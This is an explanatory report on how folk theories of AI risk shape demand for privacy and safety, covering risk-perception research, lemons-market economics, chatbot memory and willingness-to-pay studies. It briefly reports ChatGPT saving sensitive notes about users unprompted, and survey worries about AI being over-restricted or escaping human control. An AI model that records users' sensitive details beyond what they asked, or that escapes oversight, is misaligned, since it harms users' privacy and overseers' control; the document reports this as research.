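# Folk theories of AI risk among users, developers and businesses, and how they shape demand for safety

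## What a folk theory of risk is and how it turns into demand for safety

A folk theory of AI risk is an informal belief about what can go wrong with an AI system, and why. People form these beliefs from their own experience, analogies with older technology and hearsay, and then act on them. An office manager who thinks the main danger of a chatbot is that it leaks whatever staff type into it will look for a supplier with strict privacy terms. A colleague who worries more about wrong answers will want someone to check the output, and may never read the privacy terms. Both want safety, but they will spend money on different things, and either may be wrong about where the danger lies.

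Most of the concepts that help in understanding folk theories of AI risk come from research done long before chatbots. In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate the dangers of nuclear power and power mowers. Security researchers later asked home computer users what they thought a virus was. Economists had also worked out what happens to a market when buyers cannot tell good products from bad.

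A mental model is one person's internal picture of how a particular system behaves, and a folk theory is one that many people share. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of mental models from psychology into computing, and points out that people cope with a complicated system by breaking it into a few simpler parts, which can introduce errors. This report uses "practitioner" more broadly than usual, to mean anyone who uses, builds or buys AI in ordinary life or work, such as a student with a chatbot, a programmer or the owner of a small firm, as opposed to someone who studies its risks. Safety demand is whatever these people ask for, pay for, switch to or lobby for to reduce a risk they believe AI poses. Because demand depends on belief, people can demand protection from a danger that hardly exists, and a serious danger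 produces no demand if nobody believes in it.

### Viruses, hackers and ignored advice

The best-known demonstration of what a folk theory does is Rick Wash's *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), which calls folk theories "folk models". Wash, a security researcher at Michigan State University, interviewed 33 home computer users in the United States, in rounds of 23 and 10, about viruses, hackers and how they protected themselves. He identified four models of viruses and four of hackers, then examined which parts of the standard expert advice made sense to a person who held each one.

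Some of his interviewees thought of a virus as especially buggy software that crashed programs and made the machine misbehave. On this view, somebody has to download and run a virus like any other program, so a careful person avoids strange downloads and has little use for antivirus software. Others believed that hackers go after "big fish", such as rich or important people and large institutions. They saw little point in precautions against break-ins because they thought no serious criminal would bother with an ordinary family's computer.

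Both groups reasoned well from their premises, but the premises were incomplete. Wash was particularly interested in botnets, networks of hijacked home computers that criminals use to attack others. A botnet operator wants the machine and its internet connection, and does not care whether the owner is rich. Someone who expects hackers to go after big fish doesn't anticipate this kind of attacker, and so leaves the computer unprotected.

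Correcting people's false beliefs about security may not be necessary to make them safer. Wash and Rader (2011) argued in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that a mental model need not be technically correct to lead to good decisions. Someone who wrongly blames bored teenagers for every virus may still back up their files for fear of vandalism, and the backup works just as well against a criminal. A later survey of a large representative sample of US internet users fits this argument. *Too Much Knowledge* (Wash and Rader, 2015) found that people with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say they took protective action. The survey cannot show whether firm beliefs lead to action, since people who already care about security probably both form opinions about it and act. Still, it is a reason to judge the accuracy of a belief separately from its effects.

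### Why some risks feel larger than others

Folk theories concern how harm happens, but people also have a sense of how large a risk is. The usual starting point on this is the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, from handguns and surgery to food colouring. Participants then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky. The participants were a group of experts on risk and three groups of lay people: members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation), students, and members of a community club.

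The researchers compared the scores with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores followed the death estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lay groups' correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous item. The experts ranked it far lower, and they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as more dangerous than lay people did.

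Deaths explained only part of the lay groups' judgements of risk. Slovic and his colleagues also had all four groups rate the same 30 items on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how well they know it and how much they dread it. Two of these, dread and the likelihood that a mishap would kill, correlated closely with lay judgements of risk. Together with people's own estimates of deaths in a normal and in a disastrous year, they predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk scores.

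The nine qualities also tended to move together, and the researchers could reduce them to two underlying factors. Slovic's later work calls these dread and the unknown. Dread has the stronger link with perceived risk, but unfamiliarity can matter a good deal too. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of mad cow disease in 2000. The disease had just turned up in a handful of cows in Germany, and 85 percent of Germans in a poll called it a serious threat to public health. In Britain, where it had killed more than 100 people, the figure was 40 percent. The British had lived with it for 14 years. (They may also have trusted the controls on beef by then, so familiarity is probably not the whole explanation.)

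Do such results show that lay people get risk wrong? Only partly, I-beams and bridges aside.

An expert who works from long records of failure, as engineers do with steel and bridges, deserves to win an argument about risk, but nuclear power in 1979 had no such record. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out disastrous. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year, but Slovic and his colleagues noted that such technical estimates themselves rested on uncertain inferences. It is also not obviously irrational to mind a catastrophe more than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

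AI has the features that this research associates with fear. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes it as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. This classification comes from theory and may not fit a particular use of AI. A chatbot soon stops being novel to someone who opens it every morning. If familiarity affects views of AI as it seems to have affected views of British beef, regular users will worry less over time, whether or not the risk has fallen.

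### From worry to action

Many people worry about a risk and do nothing about it. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of research on why computer users ignore good security advice. It reports that in early 2018 fewer than 10 percent of Google account holders had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity beyond the password.

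Part of the explanation is that it is unusually hard to persuade people to take precautions. The reward is that something bad doesn't happen, and it might not have happened anyway. Precautions also interrupt whatever the person sat down to do. And the way they work is abstract. Few people can see why a software update keeps intruders out, while anyone can see why a heavy object against a door does.

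Das and colleagues set out three conditions that a person has to meet before acting on a threat. Awareness means understanding the threat and knowing that a remedy exists. Motivation means wanting to use the remedy. People may not want to if it takes too much effort, if they think security is someone else's job, or if they fear looking paranoid. Ability means being able to use the remedy correctly. The three conditions affect one another.

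A bookkeeper who pastes clients' accounts into a chatbot may not know that the supplier keeps the text (awareness). She may know and decide that the time saved is worth it (motivation). Or she may want to stop the supplier keeping it but fail to find the setting (ability). Her behaviour looks the same in all three cases, but a warning would help only in the first and a better menu only in the last. Folk theories mainly affect awareness, since they shape which threats people believe exist, but they also affect motivation. The big-fish theory, for example, gives people a reason not to bother. The framework also suits people who build software, and Lee, He and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Perils of Agency* to interview 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through other software.

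Das and colleagues mostly assume that the service provider is trustworthy and that the threat comes from outsiders. This is an important limit of the framework for AI, because many worries about AI concern the provider. When the provider is the threat, Das and colleagues think it wrong to leave protection to individual users and see a stronger case for regulation.

### Why safety is hard to sell

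Even if a buyer is aware, motivated and able to pay, the market may fail to supply safety because the buyer cannot see whether a product is safe. Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, since a driver rarely knows whether the old part needed replacing. The safety of an AI product is often just as hard to judge. A firm that has used a chatbot for a year without trouble cannot tell whether the supplier protected its data well or nobody happened to attack.

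Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what hidden quality can do to a market, using the example of used cars ("lemons" are bad ones). The argument is easiest to follow with made-up numbers. Say a buyer values a safe product at 150 and an unsafe one at 90, and half the products on sale are safe. A safe product costs 125 to make and an unsafe one 80. If buyers could tell them apart, safe products would sell for something between 125 and 150 and everyone would be content. A buyer who cannot tell them apart, and who is willing to take an even gamble, offers the average:

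0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 90 = 120

That offer is 5 less than a safe product costs the seller, so sellers of safe products leave the market. Once buyers realise that only unsafe products remain, they offer 90. Unsafe products still sell at a small profit, but nobody sells safe ones, even though buyers would have paid more for them than they cost the seller.

More generally, if buyers believe that a share *q* of products is safe, they offer 90 + 60*q*. Safe sellers stay only if the offer is at least 125, which requires *q* to be at least 35/60, or about 58 percent. At 60 percent, buyers offer 126 and safe sellers stay, but at 50 percent they offer only 120 and safe sellers leave. In Akerlof's own example, the quality of cars varies evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars worth *p* or less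 will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at 3*p*/4. This is always less than the price, so no cars are sold at all, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Folk theories affect demand because the buyer's figures are all beliefs. If buyers hold something like the big-fish theory and think the danger could never affect them, they will value both products at 150. A safe seller can still earn 25 on each sale, but an unsafe seller earns 70, and customers give neither a reason to spend more on safety.

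Akerlof discussed remedies such as guarantees, brand names and licensing. In the example above, a certificate that costs a safe seller less than 25 pays for itself if buyers trust it and unsafe sellers cannot get one. Such remedies do not always work as well as theory predicts. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments with credence goods, letting customers verify what they had received often failed to keep the market going. In its own simulations of this arrangement, with language models as both experts and customers, no customer ever approached an expert. I would not infer much about people from these simulations, but the earlier experiments used human participants.

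Now suppose buyers can check one feature, a "badge", and take it as a sign of safety. Adding the badge costs 5, which brings the cost of making an unsafe product to 85, and the product can then sell for as much as 150. Making it truly safe would cost another 45 but would not raise the price, because buyers cannot see the difference. Sellers will therefore compete on the badge. Once every product has one, buyers cannot use it to identify safer products, but those who have not noticed this will keep paying 150 for something worth 90 to them. If the visible feature does protect against one hazard, competition will improve that protection but leave the hidden hazards unchanged. Which feature buyers check depends largely on their folk theory.

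In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how buyers behave in this kind of market. Over ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. Participants saw neither score, only accuracy, or both. Seeing accuracy alone helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it helped less when bad systems dominated the market. Even participants who saw both scores delegated only about 58 percent of their predictions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost around 20 percent compared with delegating everything.

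This result is more encouraging for partial information than the badge example suggests. But the experimenters fixed the share of bad systems in advance, so sellers couldn't improve the accuracy score while neglecting the data. Real suppliers can, and Erlei and colleagues point out that they have good reason to advertise favourable benchmarks and leave out limitations. Sellers did respond in one of the other markets they review, healthcare, where public report cards changed patients' choices but also led providers to select patients by risk.

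### Telling what people want

What people say they would choose (stated preference) often differs from what their choices show (revealed preference). Privacy researchers call one example the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but do little to protect it.

People who say they care about a risk but do not act on it may still be sincere, because one of the three conditions for action may be missing. Das and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which over 80 percent of US adults believed they had little or no control over the data that companies and the government collected. Someone who thinks nothing will help has no reason to try, however much they care. With credence goods, a purchase also reveals little about how much the buyer values a quality they could not see.

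Interviews are the best way to find out what people believe and how they reason from it. Wang and colleagues had 21 chatbot users draw where they thought their data went and explain their drawings as they made them. But Wash's 33 interviews cannot show how many Americans believe that hackers mainly target rich or important people, and an interviewer's question may prompt someone to invent a theory on the spot.

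A survey with a representative sample, like Wash and Rader's, can show how common a belief is and whether it goes with certain habits, though the habits are usually self-reported. Answers can also depend on how the questions are worded. In earlier research, people judged concrete situations differently from abstract descriptions, so the survey described in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asks about twelve AI risks by name and then presents ten realistic uses of AI without naming the risk in any of them. Respondents can also tick "very concerned" for all twelve risks without having to give anything up.

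In priced experiments, participants have to give up money or some other benefit to get protection. This lets researchers estimate willingness to pay, the highest price a person would pay for a product or feature. Researchers can also tell what caused a choice, because they can vary one thing at a time and assign people to conditions at random. But the stakes are usually small, and the researchers decide what participants notice. For example, a privacy label on an otherwise bare screen gets more attention than it would in an app store.

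Market data, such as sales, cancellations and contracts, record what people did with their own money in everyday life, but provide much less evidence of why they did it. A customer who cancels a chatbot subscription in the week of a scandal may be protesting, or may have found a cheaper one.

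## What chatbot users believe happens to what they type

Much of the evidence on chatbot users' beliefs comes from small interview studies. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory, the feature that carries facts about a user from one conversation into later ones. The participants were aged 19 to 27 and most were students, so they probably knew more about technology than the average user.

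Users had widely different accounts of chatbot memory. Some believed that it lasts for only one conversation, and others that it is part of the model's training data. Others said the chatbot summarises what people type or picks out the important points. Many admitted that they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the memory feature.

### How a chatbot remembers

A language model keeps nothing from one message to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the chatbot's software passes the model the supplier's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The model can refer back to the start of a conversation because it receives the whole conversation again each time. A new conversation begins with an empty transcript.

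Stored memory adds two steps, which *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced in the logs of ChatGPT users. First, while answering, the model can write a short note about the user, such as that she is a vegetarian, and send it to a tool called "bio", which stores the note outside the model. Then, in later conversations, the software adds saved notes to the text the model receives, so the model can suggest a recipe without meat. Some systems look up only the notes that seem relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has since announced "dreaming", a background process that draws on many conversations to keep the picture of the user up to date. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) quotes the announcement.

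Training is a separate process in which the company collects conversations from many users and uses them to adjust the numbers inside a later version of the model. This doesn't produce a file on any one person, but the effect of one person's conversations is very hard to remove afterward. Models sometimes reproduce fragments of their training text, including names and email addresses that appeared in it only once.

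Whether a chat is used to train a model depends on the developer and the user's settings. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the privacy policies of leading developers. OpenAI and Microsoft reserved the right to train on chats but let users opt out, and Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would do the same. Google and Meta also reserved the right, but their policies gave users no clear way to opt out.

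### Four beliefs about memory

The belief that ChatGPT's memory lasts for one conversation was true before stored memory existed, and it is still true for anyone who has switched the feature off. Participants who held this belief opened a new chat to "reset" ChatGPT when it got stuck on a bad instruction. This often works, because the new chat doesn't include the old transcript. But when stored memory is on, the saved notes carry over, so opening a new chat gives little protection to someone who wants ChatGPT to forget. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who expect their words to disappear may disclose more, although the interviews do not show anyone doing so.

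Users did not ask for most of these notes. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 of them from 80 people, mainly in Europe and the United States, and found that only 4 percent followed an explicit request to remember something. About half of the notes recorded something about the user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure, and about a third of the participants had health information in their notes. OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. In a study of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, Zaman and Hoque similarly found that ChatGPT had written more than 95 percent of notes unprompted. Both teams identified requests by searching for words like "remember", so they will have missed some indirect requests, but probably too few to change the overall result.

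*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who made the opposite mistake and expected a chatbot to recall earlier sessions when it could not. One asked it to redo "the previous programming problem" and had to explain which problem that was. Users tend to discover this mistake quickly because the chatbot asks for the missing details. Those who expect too little memory may never learn they are wrong, since a saved note can go unnoticed for months.

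The participants who mistook memory for training data still had good reason to worry about training. One feared that the company had been using such data for training "from the very beginning". Confusing the two can lead people to the wrong setting, because switching off memory does not stop a company training on chats, and opting out of training does not erase the saved notes. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers showed people both controls as they chatted. Four participants opted out of training. A fifth meant to, but decided to keep sharing after reading the setting's description. Only two switched off memory, each for a particular task.

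The participants who described active processing came closest to the truth. One thought that ChatGPT extracts the points it needs and puts them in a separate "memory", which is almost exactly what the bio tool does. Another said that the chatbot adds the earlier dialogue to each new question, which is how it keeps track of a single conversation.

It isn't clear that a more accurate understanding of chatbot memory made people more careful. One participant, who thought of memory as the chatbot's own summary, left out identifying details when typing and didn't want to use the feature. Another, who thought memory ended with the conversation, also filtered out important personal data. A sample of 18 people is too small to show which belief goes with more caution.

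Not knowing how memory works is a more basic obstacle to managing it. One participant was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory at all, and so had no reason to look for the setting. Another had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. In Das and colleagues' terms, these users fall short on awareness, before motivation or ability becomes relevant.

Even users who understand the mechanism may not trust the company. The participant who accurately described the separate "memory" doubted that deleting a note would remove it from the company's database. This doubt is common. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study about sexual and reproductive health, 15 participants thought the company would probably keep copies of whatever they deleted.

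Yet people also ask for deletion. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) compares controls for chatbots that people use for emotional support, and finds that deletion and anonymity most increased their willingness to use one. Among participants who saw the option to delete a conversation, 46 percent had used it before, compared with 14 percent of those who saw the option to opt out of training. Participants said they did not fully understand the training option. Deleting a conversation is easy to understand, even if users cannot check that it worked. A supplier that wants to reassure its users therefore gains more from a delete button than from a training setting, regardless of which protects them better.

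### Who receives the data

Chatbots increasingly pass information to other services, which makes it harder to know who has it. In Wang and colleagues' drawing exercise, each of the 21 US participants went through a hotel booking twice with a fake profile, once with Google's chatbot Gemini, which searched through Google Hotels, and once with ChatGPT, which searched through the travel site Expedia. They made one drawing for each booking.

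The drawings for Gemini varied. Four participants thought that Gemini collected their details and passed them to Google, and four saw it as little more than an interface to Google. Another four treated Gemini and Google as the same thing and felt the same way about both. The remaining nine drew the data going straight from Gemini to Google Hotels, with no parent company involved.

For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew their data going from the chatbot to Expedia and left out OpenAI. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so it receives everything people type there, whether or not Expedia gets it too. The participants had noticed Expedia's logo on the screen and used it to judge who was involved.

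Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, while 16 had none about ChatGPT. All 21 wanted a privacy notice in Gemini, but six thought ChatGPT didn't need one.

Forgetting OpenAI probably doesn't explain why people worried less about ChatGPT, because eight of the nine people who left Google out of their Gemini drawings were worried anyway. Google's reputation for collecting data and people's familiarity with and trust in Expedia may explain more. The tasks also differed, since Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself while ChatGPT gave a link to Expedia's site. The study does show that a familiar logo can reassure people about a system even when they have overlooked the main recipient of their data.

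### What harmless text gives away

Careful users usually protect themselves by leaving out sensitive information. The participants in the memory study withheld identity numbers, bank details and home addresses. But a model can also infer facts that users never typed. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can anticipate such inferences (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers).

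In one study, 240 US participants read short comments, each of which allowed a language model to infer one fact about the writer. In one comment, a writer who had just turned 30 said they got more respect for driving people around, and the model concluded that the writer was a taxi driver. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation, from each of four comments.

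Participants rated the correct attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. They did best on location and relationship status and worst on occupation, which only 21 percent spotted. Because anyone who answered "very likely" to everything would get full marks on this measure, the researchers also calculated a score that gave half its weight to ruling out the other seven attributes. Participants averaged 0.58, compared with 0.50 for answering "very likely" throughout. They missed inferences the model could make and expected others it could not, so telling people to worry more would not make them more accurate. Frequent chatbot users did no better than other participants.

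Wang, Taft and colleagues then told participants what the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent that inference. Only 28 percent of the rewrites worked. In a sample of 124 rewrites, which the researchers picked to include both successes and failures, most people had paraphrased. This was the least effective method because it tended to leave the clue in place. Vaguer wording worked much better. One participant blocked an inference about an MBA by writing "my degree". ChatGPT succeeded half the time with the same instructions, but using it this way requires showing it the original text.

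The comments were synthetic, and people might be better at spotting clues in their own writing or try harder to remove them. But these participants knew they were looking for a privacy risk, while someone asking a chatbot for a recipe usually isn't thinking about one.

### Sensitive chats and a refused offer

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users. 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and as a group they considered them more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. On average, they also doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47 percent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35 percent had discussed personal finances, and about a quarter had used it for mental health support.

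The researchers also asked what people would let a chatbot access in return for more personalised answers or a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

| Access to | For personalised answers | For the premium subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |
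| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |

On average, respondents were willing to share the chats that the company already had, but nothing else. The offer was hypothetical, though, and more than 70 percent of respondents had a free account, so many may have had little interest in a product at that price. Answers also varied widely, and some people would clearly have accepted the offer.

At least 29 percent of respondents must belong to both the 82 percent and the 47 percent, since the two figures add up to 129, and at most 47 percent can. Tran and colleagues see a gap between concern and behaviour here, but these people can consider information sensitive and still share it, as patients do when they describe their symptoms to doctors. Tran and colleagues themselves build on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is violated when information flows where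 it shouldn't, given the setting in which someone shared it.

A simple calculation shows how one person could make all these choices. Suppose she shares something when its benefit *b* is greater than the chance of a leak *p* times the harm *h* that a leak would do:

*b* > *p* × *h*

Suppose a user thinks that anything she shares has a 1 percent chance of leaking each month. If her question about a rash leaked, the embarrassment would amount to 500 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 and the answer is worth 20 to her, so she asks. Her mailbox holds years of bank letters and other people's secrets, and a leak would do 50,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 500 a month, so she turns down a subscription that needs access to her mailbox and is worth 200 to her. With these invented figures, she can make both choices without being confused or insincere.

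So this looks more like a reasonable trade than a contradiction, if her estimates of *p* and *h* are roughly right. The earlier studies give some reason to doubt that they are. A user will underestimate how long the information can cause trouble if she thinks that a chat ends when she closes it, forgets that OpenAI receives what she types, or thinks that leaving out her name is enough.

Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in 21 percent of the 179,057 logged conversations they analysed. This figure includes diet and exercise, and they rated under 4 percent of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk. But they also found ChatGPT's notes could turn a passing mention of symptoms into a lasting record of a condition. Asking a chatbot about health can also have large benefits, because many people in the four countries they studied have trouble finding or affording a doctor, and a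 free chatbot may be the only source of advice available that day. Better information about ChatGPT's memory might change what these users type without stopping them from asking.

Tran and colleagues also tested which protections make sharing more acceptable. Each respondent judged 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers varied seven details at random. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was advertising or research. Respondents judged sharing more appropriate when the company had asked for consent first, anonymised the conversations and removed identifying information.

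However, losing all three protections lowered the rating by only about 7.5 points out of 100, and a typical scenario with all three in place still scored about 41, on the disapproving side of neutral. These respondents may have disliked any sharing and barely distinguished between versions of it. Removing names and numbers reassured people, but it does not prevent the inferences that Wang, Taft and colleagues studied, so part of the risk remains.

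### Wrong answers and other worries

Chatbot users worry about more than privacy. For *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, presented at the SOUPS conference on usable privacy and security, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people in the US how likely chatbots were to produce various bad outputs. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the median was 3 for misinformation and unhelpful answers, 2 for discrimination and 1.5 for offensive language. The questions left out privacy because they covered only problems that a user could see in a chatbot's output.

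Participants fell into three groups. The "Hesitant Skeptics" saw the most risk and trusted chatbots least, and 41 percent of them used one more than once a week, compared with 62 percent of the "Cautious Trusters" and 75 percent of the "Confident Adopters", who saw the least risk. Familiarity may have made regular users less worried, as it seems to have done with British people and beef, or people who were worried from the start may have used chatbots less. A single survey can't show which explanation is right. If familiarity is the cause, that is concerning, because frequent users in the inference study were no better than anyone else at recognising the risk.

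The largest body of evidence by far is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study of the company's own customers. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries, and it also sorted their answers into categories. People could raise several worries, and they raised 2.3 on average. Unreliability was the most common, at 26.7 percent, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9 percent. Surveillance and privacy came seventh, at 13.1 percent. Almost as many people, 11.7 percent, complained that AI was too restricted, and 6.7 percent mentioned existential risk, such as AI escaping human control.

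This ranking depends partly on how Anthropic asked. The interviewer first asked about people's hopes and then how AI might develop in ways that go against those hopes, which steers people towards threats to their own plans. Tran and colleagues asked about specific concerns, and their respondents were as worried about AI misusing personal information as about AI giving people inaccurate information (averages of 72.7 and 72.8 out of 100). It seems that many people worry about privacy when someone raises it, but fewer bring it up themselves.

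One likely reason is that users can notice when a chatbot makes a mistake. In a separate count, Anthropic found that 79 percent of people who discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions had experienced it themselves. Few people see their own data being leaked or misused, and if it is, they may have no way to connect the harm to something they typed.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the respondents were active users who had already found Claude worth using. The sample left out anyone who had given up on chatbots over privacy, and presumably many users who didn't want to discuss their fears with a company's AI and let the company publish the answers. When Anthropic surveyed the American public instead of its customers, only 15 percent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

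## What people pay for privacy and safety when a price is set

Tran and colleagues' respondents turned down a hypothetical subscription, so they gave up nothing by refusing. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used real money. The sums were small, with 50 of the experiment's coins worth one dollar, but fixed payoffs let the researchers compare what people offered for privacy with what it was worth to them.

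### Paying to prevent a leak

The 610 participants shopped on a simulated website. They could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI system personalise the basket, which raised its value to 35. Personalisation required three pieces of the participant's data, which might leak to another seller's pricing algorithm. After a leak, that seller would charge the participant 130 coins instead of 100 for a product worth 150.

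Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, which economists call risk. Others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent, which is called ambiguity. The researchers also varied whether people shared demographic data (gender, age and income range) or preferences, such as how patient they were. A neutral group also shared demographic data, but instead of a possible leak, they faced a lottery with the same odds of paying a 30-coin surcharge. Comparing this group with the others shows whether people dislike a leak more than losing the same amount of money.

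At a known 30 percent, personalisation was the better deal for anyone who cared only about money:

35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins, against 20 for the standard basket

The two baskets were level even at 50 percent. When people knew the odds, about half chose personalisation, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When they didn't know the odds, 56 percent of the neutral group chose it, compared with 42 percent of those who shared preferences and 34 percent of those who shared demographic data.

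A general dislike of uncertainty cannot explain this drop, because the neutral group faced the same uncertainty and was no more cautious than before. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people feared the worst about the odds of a leak. At 30 percent, personalisation has a 6-coin advantage, so only someone with a fairly strong dislike of leaks would refuse it. At 50 percent it has no advantage, so a slight dislike is enough. The explanation is plausible, but each group had only about 100 people, and the result for preference data barely reached statistical significance. Users of real AI products rarely get an exact figure for the risk, so if the explanation is right, vague privacy warnings may put off people who would have accepted the exact figure.

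Participants then bid for a privacy label that would guarantee no leak in a second round, with a new AI system and new sellers. The neutral group instead bid to skip the lottery. Everyone could bid from 0 to 30 coins, and the computer drew a random price from the same range. Anyone who had bid at least that price got the label, or skipped the lottery, and paid the drawn price rather than their bid.

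This procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, gives people a reason to bid exactly what the label is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 12 coins to someone. If she bids 8 and the price turns out to be 10, she misses a purchase that would have left her 2 coins better off. If she bids 16 and the price is 14, she has to buy at a loss of 2 coins. Bidding 12 avoids both mistakes.

The best bid depended on what a person would do without the label. Someone who would otherwise take the standard basket should bid 15 coins, because the label lets her swap a basket worth 20 for one worth 35 without risking a leak. Someone who would personalise anyway gains only protection from the leak. With a 30 percent chance of a leak, that protection is worth 9 coins on average, plus whatever she would pay to avoid the unpleasantness. It is never worth more than 15, because she could also avoid the leak by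 giving up 15 coins and taking the standard basket.

Bids for the label averaged close to 15 coins. People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 on average, more than the label could be worth to them, and people who had avoided it bid 13.6, whereas theory predicts the opposite pattern. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for transparency about data security, and overpay for certainty.

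The bids are weaker evidence of demand for privacy than this suggests. The neutral group offered about as much to skip a lottery, so most of the money was probably insurance against losing coins. The optimal bid of 15 was also the midpoint of the permitted range, so people who picked a number near the middle without much thought would look well informed. Participants could revise their bids after learning what had happened. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs, which is a clearer sign that people minded the leak itself.

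Erlei and colleagues warn that their perfect label sets an upper bound on what real labels could achieve. Participants could rely on it completely, but other researchers have found that Apple's privacy labels for apps do not always match the apps' policies. A label that only halved the chance of a leak, from 30 to 15 percent, would save a personaliser 4.5 coins on average instead of 9, and she would still have to believe it. A leak in the experiment also cost a known sum almost immediately, while a real leak may do harm years later or not at all, and that harm is hard to estimate in advance. In an earlier field experiment that the paper cites, many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for a more private option.

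### How a conjoint experiment values one feature

A bid of this kind prices one thing at a time. In a conjoint experiment, people rate or choose between hypothetical products that combine several features in different ways. Because the features vary at random, researchers can estimate each one's effect without asking anyone what privacy is worth.

Suppose two chatbot plans are identical, except that one supplier promises not to train on its customers' chats. At the same price, 62 percent of people choose the plan with the promise. In other rounds that plan costs more, and its lead disappears when it costs $5 a month extra. The promise is then worth about $5 a month to these respondents. Researchers usually estimate this from all the choices at once, by giving each plan a score that predicts how often people choose it:

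score = 0.5 × (promise not to train) − 0.1 × (monthly price in dollars)

The promise adds 0.5 to the score and each extra dollar in price takes away 0.1, so the promise makes up for a price increase of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 dollars.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 US users of AI assistants to choose six times between two hypothetical plans, with the option of choosing neither. They valued avoiding human review of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and avoiding training on their chats at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

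People would pay almost four times as much to keep a stranger from reading their messages as to keep the messages out of training, perhaps because a stranger reading them is much easier to picture. About 60 percent of respondents did not know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and the difference was larger than that associated with a one-point rise in concern on a five-point scale. The survey cannot show that learning about training makes people act, since people who want protection may look up the policy first.

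I trust the order of Zou's three features more than the dollar amounts, because nobody had to buy a plan and the estimates leave out the choices in which people wanted neither plan. More than 80 percent of respondents said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Respondents named price as their main reason for 38 percent of choices, ahead of human review at 29 percent and training at 16 percent.

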